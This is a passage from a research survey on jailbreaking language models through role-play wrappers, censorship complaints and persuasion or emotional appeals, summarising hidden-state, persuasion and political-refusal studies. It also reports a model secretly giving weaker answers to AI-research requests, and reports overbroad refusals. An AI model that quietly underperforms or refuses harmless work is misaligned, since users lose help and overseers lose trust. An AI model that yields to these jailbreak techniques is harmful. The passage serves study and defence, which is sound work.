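ρ(δ | r) = ⟨δ, r⟩ / (‖r‖² + ε)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which multiplies matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results. The bottom is the squared length of r, plus a tiny constant (ε = 10⁻⁸) that prevents division by zero. A score near 1 means the wrapped requests show about as much difference along the original direction as the plain ones, and a score near 0 means little of that difference remains.

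Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If r is (4, 0) and δ is (3, 2), the score is 12/16, or 0.75. If δ shrinks to (0.4, 0.6), the score is 1.6/16, or 0.10. The second number in each δ has no effect on the score because the second number in r is 0.

Chowdhury and colleagues call the score at the request "harmfulness retention" and the score at the start of the reply "refusal transfer". The table gives the ranges of both scores for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, averaged over the last quarter of each model's layers.

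| Test set and outcome | Harmfulness retention | Refusal transfer |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, refusal reversed | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
| AdvBench, refusal retained | 0.74–0.83 | 0.26–0.30 |
| HarmBench, refusal reversed | 0.79–0.85 | 0.17–0.25 |
| HarmBench, refusal retained | 0.76–0.85 | 0.35–0.40 |

Qwen3 showed the same drop on AdvBench, from 0.76 at the request to 0.07 where the reply begins. Qwen3 has no scores for retained refusals because it never refused a wrapped request.

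The researchers call this drop safety-relay attenuation. Most of it occurred whether or not the jailbreak worked, since refusal transfer was low even when the model kept refusing. Reversed refusals differed from retained ones by a further 0.15 to 0.21 on AdvBench. Some of the retained groups were tiny, and one had only two requests, compared with 500 reversed ones. But the gap persisted when the researchers used a common reference for both groups and excluded wrappers with fewer than 20 retained refusals.

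Some of the contrast between the two places arises because these models process text from left to right. Any part of a wrapper that comes after the request can't change the hidden states at the request, whereas the hidden states at the markers, which come last, can reflect everything before them. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that high retention at the request is partly due to this processing order, and they present the drop as a pattern without claiming to have found its mechanism.

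Low refusal transfer also doesn't mean the information about harm is gone. On AdvBench, the average difference at the start of the reply had shrunk to between 17% and 29% of the length it had for plain requests, and had changed direction. A different measurement might still recover the distinction from what remained.

### Editing the hidden states

Chowdhury and colleagues edited the hidden states to test whether they affect the reply. In an experiment they call repair, they took wrapped harmful requests and, at the point where the reply begins, added back the difference that the wrapper had removed. With the best settings, the models refused up to 100% of the requests they had answered before. In the opposite experiment, they removed the original difference from plain requests, and up to 96.8% of earlier refusals disappeared. The prompts did not change in either experiment, so the edits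 to the hidden states must have caused the change in behaviour.

These figures show how large the effect can be but are a poor guide to its usual size, because the researchers calculated each edit from the same requests on which they tested it and reported the best layer and strength. Qwen3 also responded unevenly. On AdvBench, repair raised its refusals by 99.2 and 100 percentage points for two of the wrappers but by only 0.2 for another. Removing the difference from plain requests never lowered its AdvBench refusals by more than 6.4 points.

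A later set of edits was tested on requests that had not been used to calculate them. Each edit moved the hidden states towards their average for prompts that lacked one part of the wrapper. In Llama, one edit cut harmful answers by 54.5 percentage points but raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points. In Gemma, the same kind of edit cut harmful answers by 71.7 points but raised false refusals by 87.4. Such edits would make poor safeguards because they also block many harmless requests.

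The researchers then looked inside Llama for smaller components that might be responsible. They tested attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. For each request, they replaced the output of three heads in one layer with the output those heads had produced when one part of the wrapper was missing. Harmful answers fell by 56.2 points on 258 requests (95% interval 49.6 to 62.6). Doing the same with two random groups of heads didn't have a similar effect.

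This edit changed refusals of harmless requests by no more than 0.4 points, which looks like a much better tradeoff. However, only 14.3% of the harmless requests had received a useful answer in that wrapper before the edit, so the test couldn't show much about how the edit affects honest users. The researchers had also used most of the 258 requests in earlier analyses, which makes them a weaker check than new ones.

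It is also unclear why the three heads affect whether Llama answers, though they clearly do. Chowdhury and colleagues suspected that the heads distinguish an instruction to act something out from an instruction to analyse it. That explanation did not hold up, because the results also changed when the researchers swapped head outputs between two wordings of the same kind of instruction.

### Parts of a wrapper together and alone

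The wrappers in the study consist of a persona, a scenario and closing instructions about the task and the answer. Chowdhury and colleagues tested all eight combinations of these parts while keeping the request the same. In three of the models, plain requests produced harmful help 13.9% of the time on average. Adding a single part raised this rate by between 3.7 and 12.5 percentage points. Adding all three raised it by 66 points, to 80.2%, compared with the increase of about 22 points expected from summing their separate effects.

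The persona had the smallest effect on its own, at 3.7 points. This is consistent with *RoleCDE* (2026), which tested role-playing models on dilemmas where the role's values conflicted with the values from their safety training. The models systematically followed their training. If a role alone seldom overrides a model's training, jailbreak prompts that rely only on a role should usually fail, as they did in the wrapper study.

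*RoleCDE* treats it as a fault when a model playing a villain keeps making the decent choice, because the character is then unconvincing. In the paper, fine-tuning models to reason better about the trade-off between staying in character and acting decently reduced the problem. More convincing characters are a sensible aim for writers and game designers, but training for them pushes a model in the same direction as a jailbreak persona does, so developers who do this would have reason to test refusals again afterwards.

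The figures for combined parts depend heavily on the automatic judges, which marked 9,302 of 58,496 replies (16%) as uncertain. Across all four models, two of the parts together raised harmful answers by 35 points more than the sum of their separate effects. This extra effect would disappear if every uncertain label were wrong in the direction least favourable to the finding. Errors that one-sided are unlikely, but no representative human check of the labels rules them out. The extra effect vanished when the third part was already present, perhaps because harmful answers were already too common to increase much further.

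### Reasoning, larger models and a proposed repair

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might help them detect the request behind the role. In Qwen3, this made little difference. With reasoning switched on, wrapped requests produced harmful answers 91.1% of the time on AdvBench and 87.9% on HarmBench, compared with 97.4% and 87.5% without it. Refusal transfer stayed low in both settings, but Chowdhury and colleagues measured it before the reasoning began, so their scores don't reflect what happened during the reasoning.

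Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowing-but-doing* that a model playing a role can give a harmful answer even when its written reasoning acknowledges the safety risk, according to Chowdhury and colleagues. The paper's title refers to "moral disengagement", a psychology term for the ways people excuse themselves for acting against their own standards.

The two studies reach similar conclusions from different evidence. Written reasoning is easy to read but may omit what actually led to the answer, while hidden states are closer to the computation but much harder to interpret. Both studies suggest that the role doesn't simply hide the harm from the model, because the written reasoning mentions the risk and the harm signal doesn't fade at the request.

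A natural fix is to link the harm and refusal signals, so that a strong harm signal triggers a refusal. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) attempt this in *HARC* by coupling the representations of harm and refusal, according to Chowdhury and colleagues. *HARC* also tracks both signals as the model writes its reply, while the relay measurements stop where the reply begins.

Tying refusal to the harm signal, if it works, could reduce false refusals as well as jailbreaks, because Zhao and colleagues found that the signal is usually low for harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses. On Qwen2, however, the signal missed almost half of the successful jailbreak templates, so a refusal tied to it would presumably have missed them too.

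Evidence on larger models is limited. Chowdhury and colleagues tried one of their wrappers on Llama-3.1-70B, and harmful answers on AdvBench rose from 2.5% to 34.2%. The model still refused 64.8% of the wrapped requests, compared with 8.5% for their main Llama model, which has 8B parameters. This suggests that the larger model resists role-play better, although the comparison covers only one wrapper and the scoring may have differed. When the larger model's refusals failed, the internal pattern was the same, with a score of 0.74 at the request and 0.07 where the reply begins.

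Developers of the leading commercial models keep the internal numbers private, so outside researchers can't make these measurements and can only count how often the models answer. The low success rates in *PrompTrend* suggest that most circulated prompts now fail, but those rates cover prompts of every kind, so they can't show whether role-play still works better than other framings.

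## Appeals to freedom of speech and charges of censorship

Some jailbreak prompts describe a refusal as silencing the chatbot or censoring the user, and present an answer as the remedy. This complaint can contain three different claims: that the model deserves to speak freely, that the user has a right to the information, and that the refusal is biased or political. People easily confuse these claims, partly because the word "uncensored" fits all of them.

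### What each claim asserts

The claim that the model deserves to speak usually appears in the description of a persona. For example, a visitor might tell a museum's chatbot to answer as a magician whom no society can silence. This asks the model to play a role without giving it an argument to evaluate. A visitor can also make the claim directly, by telling the chatbot that the museum is censoring it and that it should speak its mind.

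A user who invokes a right to information is arguing with the model, because that right would belong to the user. The visitor might write that taxpayers paid for the vanishing cabinet and so have a right to know how it works.

A charge of bias is also an argument to the model, but it is about how the chatbot applies its rule. The visitor points out that the chatbot explained a French magician's card trick earlier, and concludes that the chatbot is protecting the English magician who built the cabinet. Whether the chatbot is doing so is largely a question of fact, and the visitor may be right.

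### How often they appear

Nobody seems to have counted any of the three. The nearest evidence comes from the character descriptions that Feng and colleagues coded, where freedom mostly means freedom from ethics. One of their examples describes a character who seems friendly but promotes illegal behaviour, and it does not mention speech or censorship. None of their eight sentence types is a claim about free speech.

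*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* lists the 20 most common keywords that a keyword-extraction program found in its jailbreak prompts. They include "openai" (107 times), "ethics" (44) and "guidelines" (32), but no word for free speech or censorship. The rarest keyword on the list appeared 25 times, so "censorship" could have appeared 20 times without making the list. Jailbreak prompts were more likely than ordinary ones to name OpenAI, perhaps because they discuss the company policy that the user wants to override. That pattern could reflect complaints about censorship or plain instructions to ignore the policy.

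A count would also be weak evidence of what users believe. When Yu and colleagues asked people to attempt jailbreaks, 41 participants in the "Expert" groups (95.3%) imitated existing prompts to some degree. They often reused stock phrases, such as a claim to be testing how models handle controversial topics. A user may likewise have copied a speech about liberty along with the rest of the wrapper.

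No study appears to have isolated the effect of free-speech appeals on compliance. A fair test would send the same request with and without the appeal, keeping the persona, the length and the rules about the answer the same. Without such a test, nobody can say whether these appeals make a jailbreak prompt more likely to work.

### Refusals of political requests

Safeguards can't treat every complaint about censorship as hostile, because some refusals are mistaken and some may be political. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure political refusals in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* They built a set of 3,600 politically sensitive prompts and sent them to seven models released between 2023 and January 2025.

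Half of the prompts started as tweets from Germany, France, India, Turkey and Russia that Twitter had removed or withheld, either under its own policies or at a government's request. The researchers had a language model identify what was sensitive in each tweet and turn it into an explicit request. The other half started as a public collection of prompts on subjects sensitive in China, such as Taiwan's sovereignty and the Hong Kong protests. The language model wrote versions of these set in other countries, including the United States, France and Russia. One resulting prompt asks how American protesters could regroup if the authorities detained their leaders, which many people would consider a legitimate question.

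Yadav and colleagues define censorship as a refusal caused by the political sensitivity of a request. To distinguish it from a refusal on safety grounds, they used GPT-4o to extract the topic of every prompt, then asked the model being tested whether it could answer questions about that topic. A model that refuses only harmful requests should agree, so they counted a refusal of this second prompt as censorship.

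In the main example, Qwen 2.5 32B, a Chinese model, declined to explain how to undermine the "One China" principle in support of Taiwan's sovereignty, but it answered a parallel request about challenging the European Union's authority in support of French sovereignty. It also declined to answer a milder question about whether it could help with diplomatic strategies for Taiwan's recognition.

The table shows how often each model refused completely, leaving out irrelevant or nonsensical replies. The last column is from a separate test in which a wrapper told the model that it was uncensored.

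| Model | Explicit request | Topic only | Explicit request in "uncensored" wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 21.0% | 2.2% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 26.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 4.8% | 65.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5% | 7.0% | 29.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.9% | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 (distilled, 70B) | 25.8% | 11.8% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% | 62.7% |

Every model refused far less often when the prompt only named the topic. The researchers summarise the change with a score, S = 1 − Rc/Rr, where Rr is the refusal rate for explicit requests and Rc is the rate for topics alone. GPT-4o's score is 1 − 7.0/37.4, or about 81%. A low score means that the model kept refusing even when given only the topic. DeepSeek R1 (54%) and Llama 3.1 8B (58%) scored lowest, and the researchers concluded that most refusals by these two models were associated with censorship.

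The numbers don't fully support that conclusion. A score of 54% means that the refusal rate for topics was 46% of the rate for explicit requests. The 26.7% in the table for Llama 3.1 8B is also weak evidence because 87% of the model's replies to the topic prompts were irrelevant or nonsensical. That figure is based on the remaining 13%, and complete refusals made up only 3.5% of all its replies. DeepSeek R1's 11.8% is better evidence because almost all of its replies were usable. Even so, some of the extracted topics may have described something harmful, and declining those could be an ordinary safety refusal.

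Some models also gave partial refusals, such as an answer mixed with disapproval. Mixtral did so for 24.1% of the topic prompts and Llama 3.3 70B for 19.9%. A user who asks about a political subject and gets a reluctant half-answer may well suspect bias, although that reply counts as compliance in the table. The study also leaves out "soft censorship", such as an answer that omits inconvenient facts.

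### Whether politics caused the refusals

In the half of the set adapted from Chinese prompts, the models complied most often with requests about the United States and France and refused most often when the subject was China or Russia. Yadav and colleagues conclude that refusals don't differ across countries, because a model that often complies for one country also tends to comply for others. Models do rank similarly across countries, but Qwen and Llama 3.1 8B both refused requests about China noticeably more often than those about the United States. This could reflect political filtering, or a prompt written about Taiwan could become milder when a program changes the country to France.

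In a further experiment, researchers edited two models' internal representations to remove the concept of politics. They located the concept by comparing 150 political prompts with 150 prompts about taboo subjects unrelated to politics. After the edit, refusals of explicit requests fell from 63.1% to 14.9% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 21.0% to 9.4% in OLMo. This suggests that many of Llama's refusals depended on the prompts being political, since the edit was meant to leave any harmful content in place. But the same kind of edit made LlamaGuard 3, a model that developers use as a filter, fail on every prompt, so some of the fall in refusals could be due to damage to the models.

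Before the edit, LlamaGuard 3 classed 44.2% of the explicit requests as unsafe. PromptGuard, another filter, labelled 95.9% malicious and 4.0% jailbreaks, even though the requests had no wrapper. Its labels hardly changed after the edit, which the researchers took as a sign of resilience. But a filter that flags nearly every political request can't help a developer decide which ones are dangerous. A user it blocked would have some reason to complain of censorship, whatever the filter's designers intended.

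### The "uncensored" wrapper

The last column of the table comes closest to testing the effect of telling a model that it should speak freely. The wrapper described the model as uncensored and having no ethical rules, but it also included a threat to harm an animal whenever the model refused, so the results can't isolate the effect of the language about censorship.

The wrapper worked poorly. Complete refusals fell in three models and rose in four, with the largest increases in Qwen (27 percentage points) and GPT-4o (25 percentage points). Direct answers, without any expression of reluctance, became more common only in Llama 3.3 70B, rising from 58.2% to 61.8% of replies. In Llama 3.1 8B, both refusals and direct answers fell because 88% of replies were irrelevant or nonsensical. The published breakdown for GPT-4o adds up to only 92%, so the exact increase in its refusals is uncertain.

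One plausible explanation for the increases is that developers had trained some of these models on similar wrappers, so the wording itself prompted a refusal, but the study didn't test this. If this explanation is right, a sincere user who complains about censorship in words that resemble a known jailbreak could make such a model more likely to refuse.

### Why people try to get past a refusal

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) surveyed 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least weekly. In mid-2024, 231 of them said they had tried to make a chatbot produce something it had refused. Of these, 129 wanted to explore the chatbot's limits, 121 wanted entertainment and 120 wanted specific information. Some gave more than one reason.

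The survey did not list protest against censorship as an answer, so it can't show how common that motive is. Two people wrote in other reasons. One was writing a book that included a gory scene. The other believed that the chatbot had misread the request and that they were "doing nothing wrong" by persisting. This second person was complaining about a mistaken refusal and did not suggest a political motive. Grosse and Ebert doubt that "jailbreaking" is the right word for most of this behaviour and suggest that many people are simply exploring a new technology.

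Those who see jailbreaking as resistance to censorship can make a reasonable case. A few companies decide what their chatbots will discuss, users have no vote on the rules, and a refusal seldom comes with a full explanation or a way to appeal. People have also long reworded messages to get past state censors. Yadav and colleagues cite earlier research on keyword-based censorship, which often misclassified activists' calls to action and led users to invent new ways of writing. Someone who disguises a question about a banned protest uses the same technique as someone who disguises a request for a weapon, but they have different goals and are evading rules made by different people.

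A public dispute in June 2026 involved a similar grievance but no jailbreaking. Anthropic had disclosed on page 13 of a technical document about Claude Fable 5 that the model would give weaker answers to requests that seemed aimed at developing advanced language models. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, users would not have been notified. Fortune (2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, calling the company "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage".

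The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff", in a statement that Willison quotes. It kept the restriction but made it visible. Flagged requests now go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and users can see the switch. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals.

The company was replying to criticism of hidden limits on AI research, so it didn't address the arguments of people who jailbreak chatbots on principle. But it did treat the breadth of a restriction as a judgement that can be wrong, and its response shows that open criticism can change a policy quickly, at least when the critics are well known. An ordinary user with the same complaint has much less influence, which may be part of a jailbreak's appeal.

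### Whether the claims justify an answer

The right to free speech protects a speaker from being silenced, but it doesn't oblige anyone else to say what the speaker wants to hear. A company whose chatbot won't explain a trick has not stopped the user from talking about it.

Granting the right to free speech to the model doesn't help much either. Whether a language model could have such a right is a philosophical question that a jailbreak prompt doesn't settle. Even if it could, freedom to speak would include freedom to stay silent, which these prompts typically don't allow. Feng and colleagues quote a sentence from a circulated prompt that forbids the supposedly unconstrained character to refuse any question, so the character has to follow the user's rules in place of the developer's.

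The appeal to a right to information is strong for the text of a law or the conduct of an election, but weak for a magician's trade secret or instructions for hurting people. It is also usually a claim against whoever holds the information, such as a government department. Still, people who rely on chatbots to find things out lose more from a refusal than people who have other sources.

If a charge of bias is correct, the developer should change the rule or apply it evenly. That doesn't mean the model should answer the current request, since applying the rule evenly could mean refusing comparable requests too. The model also can't easily judge the charge during a conversation, because it can't see how it has treated other users. The developer can test for bias by sending matched requests that differ only in the country, party or group they mention.

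Overbroad refusal is a real problem even when the subject isn't political. Understanding AI reports that Claude Fable 5 handed the question "What is protein?" to a weaker model, apparently because its filters were so strict, although the question received a normal answer soon afterwards. Anthropic said it was working to reduce such errors. Some measured rates are very low. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi reports that the model refused 0.04% of harmless requests that came with plenty of context. Short questions about contentious subjects provide much less context, so that figure doesn't rule out overbroad refusals of them.

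## Appeals to empathy and other persuasion

Complaints about censorship imply that the user is owed an answer, while emotional appeals make a refusal seem unkind. A user making an emotional appeal can state the request plainly and add a reason why any decent listener would grant it, without needing a fictional world or special mode.

### What emotional appeals do

Suppose a visitor tells the museum's chatbot that her late father built vanishing cabinets, and that she longs to hear one explained the way he would have. This appeal to grief or nostalgia presents the secret as a family memory. It draws attention to the one person the answer would help and away from the magician it would harm. If she asks for the explanation in her father's voice, she also adds a persona.

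Another visitor claims that a volunteer is stuck inside the cabinet and running short of air. An appeal to urgent need makes every alternative, including calling the stage crew, look too slow. If the claim were true, there would be a strong reason to answer, so developers can't simply train a model to ignore such appeals.

Some prompts describe the good that an answer would do. For example, a prompt might say that a children's hospital wants to perform a trick and needs to know how. The benefit is specific and easy to picture, whereas the harm of revealing a trade secret is vague. This appeal overlaps with justification because it gives a reason as well as stirring a feeling.

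In an appeal to guilt, the user blames the chatbot for what follows a refusal. For example, after a museum's chatbot refuses a visitor's request, he writes that his daughter is now in tears and that the chatbot did this to her. He leaves out the museum's rule behind the refusal and any other help the chatbot offered.

In 2023, users circulated a prompt called the "grandma exploit", which had the chatbot play the user's grandmother. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that it obtained instructions for making a bomb. The prompt combined role-play with an emotional appeal, so its success doesn't show whether either would have worked alone.

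It is hard to say how common emotional appeals are. Persuasion of all kinds appeared in 18% of the Rome students' conversations, but Giarrusso and colleagues grouped emotional appeals with returned favours and reminders of past cooperation. They put urgency in a separate group, and some appeals to guilt would probably fall into another, coercion.

### Forty persuasion techniques

Zeng and colleagues listed 40 persuasion techniques drawn from decades of research in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing. They count 13 strategies among these techniques, although their table names 15. The emotion-based strategy consists of positive emotional appeal, negative emotional appeal and storytelling. Other strategies rely on evidence, credibility, social norms, relationships, exchange, threats or deception.

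Several of the appeals to the museum's chatbot would not count as part of the emotional strategy. Time pressure counts as scarcity, and an invented hospital would count as misrepresentation, a form of deception. No technique is named for guilt. Because other techniques can also appeal to emotion, a low score for the three emotional techniques would not mean that emotion has little effect.

To test the techniques, the researchers had a language model rewrite 42 harmful requests, three for each of 14 categories in OpenAI's usage policy. The model rewrote every request 20 times with each technique, which produced 33,600 prompts for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 then scored the replies from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a successful jailbreak.

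GPT-3.5 blocked all the plain requests. Logical appeal and endorsement by an authority were among the most effective techniques, succeeding over 60% of the time in some categories, while threats were generally weak. Negative emotional appeals worked better on requests about political campaigning than on requests for unauthorised legal advice, and logical appeals showed the opposite pattern. However, each category had only three requests, so one unusual request could produce such a difference.

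The study is best known for a higher figure, an attack success rate of at least 92% on Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. That figure comes from a second experiment with 50 requests, in which the researchers could run through all 40 techniques up to ten times and counted a request as a success if any attempt worked. With up to 400 attempts per request, even a method that rarely works can score highly. The figure also combines all the techniques, so it doesn't show how much the emotional ones contributed. The method never succeeded in three rounds on two Claude models of the same period.

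Rewriting a prompt can also change what it asks for. One published example of a negative emotional appeal expresses despair about the damage a dangerous device can do, then asks for only a high-level description. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) rewrote 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, as requests for an explanation of the same topic, and 263 were no longer refused. Some of the success that Zeng and colleagues credit to persuasion may also come from asking for less, although their strict scoring limits how much this could explain.

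### The Wharton experiments

Researchers at the Generative AI Labs at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton business school have tested persuasion in two studies with Robert Cialdini, a psychologist known for seven principles of persuasion. His principles are that people tend to defer to authority, act consistently with earlier commitments, help those they like, return favours (reciprocity), value what is scarce, follow what others do (social proof) and favour members of their own group (unity).

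In *Call Me A Jerk* (July 2025), Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues tested these principles on GPT-4o mini. They used two requests, one for an insult and one for a way to make lidocaine, a regulated anaesthetic. For each principle, they wrote a prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length and tone that didn't. Across 28,000 conversations, the model complied on average 33.3% of the time with the control prompts and 72.0% of the time with the persuasive ones.

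Compliance under the control prompts varied far more than this average suggests. GPT-4o mini complied with the lidocaine request 0.7% of the time with the commitment control and 99.9% of the time with the liking control, though neither prompt was meant to persuade. Incidental differences between prompts therefore changed the result about as much as the strongest principle did. This variation supports the researchers' warning against using their figures to rank the principles.

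The effect also shrank when Meincke and colleagues added three more insults and two more drugs to the tests, with the average increase in compliance falling from 39 percentage points to 28. In a small trial with the larger GPT-4o, persuasion raised compliance in only about half of the conversations, partly because the model sometimes complied or refused regardless of the prompt's wording. The researchers now call the 2025 work a preliminary study.

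Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues published their main study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, in *PNAS* in May 2026. They tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on. They asked for help making six regulated substances, each from a different category, and ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, persuasion principle and type of prompt. Across the 126,000 conversations, compliance was 35.3% without persuasion and 51.3% with it.

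| Principle | What the persuasive prompt supplied | Without | With | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | An easier, related request that the model had already answered | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity | A shared identity, such as family | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof | A suggestion that others commonly do the same | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | A request from a famous expert | 25% | 35% | 10 |
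| Scarcity | A limit on the time available | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking | Praise for the model | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | A favour done for the model beforehand | 24% | 31% | 7 |

All 21 combinations of model and principle showed an increase, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. This is strong evidence that wording of this kind can sway current small models from three companies.

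The percentages don't estimate how often these models help people make drugs. The researchers chose substances for which the models neither always refused nor always complied, because otherwise persuasion couldn't have a visible effect. They also had another model grade the replies on three levels. Dolan (2026) reports in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* that the headline rates cover compliance "in some capacity", so a reply could count even if it left out quantities and temperatures. The grading model's scores had a correlation of about 0.73 with those of human raters on a sample of 70 conversations, which is reasonable agreement but leaves room for a fair number of errors.

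The university publicised the study in July in Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards*, which reports the May results and no newer experiment. The business school's version, published under the same title in Knowledge at Wharton, adds an example. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with a request about a steroid 6% of the time when the prompt described the person asking as an unfamiliar woman, and 66% of the time when it described her as the model's sister.

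The same article reports that persuasion more than doubled the odds of compliance, which is easy to misread because odds are the ratio of successes to failures. The share of conversations in which the model complied rose by less than half, and the odds calculated from the two overall averages rose by a factor of about 1.9.

Newer models seem harder to persuade with obvious tactics. Meincke and colleagues found that the models sometimes identified a tactic, such as flattery, in their written reasoning. Two of the researchers told Dolan that compliance "plummets" when this happens, and that they had to make time pressure less conspicuous before it worked. The 16-point average therefore comes from prompts that the researchers had partly adapted to avoid that reaction, and a user's first clumsy attempt might do worse or even backfire.

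The researchers also suggest that the weakness lies beneath the models' explicit reasoning, because persuasion still worked with reasoning switched on. But they didn't test the same models with reasoning off. The effect was smaller than in 2025, which could be due to reasoning, newer safety training or the change in requests.

Persuasion also had an effect in other experiments, but the kind that worked best differed between them. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) tested Cialdini's principles on several open models. Scarcity had the most influence overall, followed closely by social proof, while reciprocity had the least. The order varied by model. Authority came last for Llama 3 but ranked high for Gemma and Phi-4, and unity came first for DeepSeek.

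### How much of the effect belongs to empathy

None of Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion is an appeal to pity. In the Wharton researchers' tests, the liking prompt praised the model and the reciprocity prompt did it a favour. Unity comes closest because the request comes from a sister and draws on family feeling, but she isn't grieving or in danger, and she doesn't say that a refusal would hurt her.

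Even the effect of kinship is uncertain in that example. The comparison was with a request from a stranger, which may have made the model more cautious than a request with no stated source. Both versions also told the model to act as a chemistry student.

Commitment had the largest effect, and it may have little to do with emotion. When the model reads the forbidden request, the conversation already contains its full answer to a similar one, and it may simply continue the pattern. But in Jordan's tests, first asking a harmless factual question on the same topic made all nine models less likely to answer the request that followed. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the answer rate fell from 29.8% to 0.3%. Jordan's requests asked for contentious opinions about institutions, so the figures aren't directly comparable with Wharton's. Still, they suggest that the content of the earlier exchange matters more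 than a general tendency to keep cooperating.

Appeals to authority have the most evidence behind them, though their measured effect is sometimes small. In *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models multiple-choice hospital decisions, some of which included an unsafe order from a superior. Other versions used urgency, threats, the example of colleagues or an assurance that someone else would take responsibility, but no version appealed to pity.

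Without a safety reminder, the models chose a harmful option in 16.0% of cases under pressure from authority and 14.3% with no pressure, a gap of 1.7 points. A one-sentence reminder to check or escalate unsafe instructions had a much larger effect, lowering the harmful share under authority pressure to 9.6%. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the paper's overall averages lie outside the range it gives for the separate conditions, which shouldn't be possible.

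*The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) comes closest to varying emotion alone. It measured how strongly six commercial models endorsed premature decisions when a user described the same facts neutrally or with distress. The researchers checked that the facts matched and that only the distress version expressed emotion. Distress raised the average endorsement score by about 14 points, from 27.9 to 41.8, according to an independent judge. The effect was positive in all three subject areas but differed sharply between models. It was between 13 and 25 points for the two Gemini models, depending on the judge, and not statistically significant for Claude Opus.

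This is good evidence that distress can make some models more agreeable, but agreeing with a hasty decision is different from giving a forbidden answer. The 14 points are on an endorsement score, so they can't be compared with the Wharton study's 10 points for authority or 36 for commitment, which are differences in how often a model complied.

An experiment on small models shows how difficult it is to isolate the effect of emotion. *Under Pressure* (2026) gave the models coding problems that they couldn't honestly solve within the rules, then sent follow-up messages in different tones, such as calm, urgency and shame. But the instructions in these messages also differed. The calm one asked for the most truthful answer, while the one labelled "pressure" said that a narrow shortcut was acceptable. If a model cheated more after the pressure message, it might only have been following the instructions.

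There is even less evidence on guilt. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) includes one scenario in which a user uses guilt and emotional pressure to try to get unsafe medical advice. Advice from GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini became much less safe at the second turn. GPT-4o kept stating clearly that it was an AI while its advice grew less safe, so that reminder doesn't mean the advice is sound. All three models could fail under this pressure, but a single scenario with no calm version for comparison doesn't show that the guilt caused the failure.

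No one seems to have tested the same forbidden request with and without an appeal to pity while changing nothing else. Until someone does, we won't know how much of persuasion's effect comes from empathy. The Wharton average doesn't measure this because it comes entirely from other appeals.

### Imitation and considerate training

Meincke and colleagues offer two reasons why persuasion works on language models. Models learn from human writing, in which people often give in to experts, friends and people in a hurry, and may reproduce that pattern. Developers then train the models to give replies that human raters find polite and helpful, which could make them even more likely to give in.

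Some evidence supports imitation as an explanation. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that a model became more likely to comply when the prompt claimed that people in a survey had said it should, while the same claim about AIs had no effect. Imitation would explain the difference, because human writing contains many examples of people following other people and hardly any of people following AIs. The article gives no figures, however. Zeng and colleagues point out that the word "persuasion" appears more than 1.5 million times in a widely used collection of training text, but this shows only that the subject is common.

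Simple imitation should also produce effects about as large as those seen in people, but the increases in the 2025 Wharton study were about ten times larger than is typical in social science experiments. The study's controls suggest this was partly because GPT-4o mini was extremely sensitive to wording in general.

Jordan's main experiment, a more direct challenge, tested the door-in-the-face technique, in which someone makes a large request, is refused, and then makes a smaller one. Refusing the large request tends to make people more likely to agree to the smaller one. Psychologists still dispute why, and one proposed explanation is guilt about refusing.

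Four of Anthropic's models were more likely to answer a request after refusing a larger one. Claude Opus 5 answered the smaller request 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% of the time after refusing the larger one. The same sequence lowered the rate by 15.5 to 23 points on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All these models presumably learned from a lot of similar human writing, so the effect should not reverse between them if they were only copying how people respond.

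These differences suggest that the cause lies in later training, which varies more between developers. A model trained to be considerate may treat disappointing an upset user as a fault in its reply, which would be an example of the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues described. Zeng and colleagues suggest that Claude resisted their prompts because Anthropic used AI feedback as well as human feedback. Distress had no clear effect on Claude Opus, which would also fit this explanation.

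The evidence for considerate training is circumstantial. A developer might also have trained a model directly against persuasion, or started with different training text. Company policy can't be the full explanation either, because Haiku 4.5 moved in the opposite direction from Anthropic's other models in Jordan's test. Researchers could test the explanation better by giving the same emotional appeals to one model before and after its training on human preferences. This is possible with open models, but the Wharton group studied closed ones and could test only the finished versions.

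Neither explanation requires the model to feel anything. A guilty-sounding reply shows what text the model produces, and the experiments measure only whether a prompt's wording changes that text.

### Why distress is not a ground for suspicion

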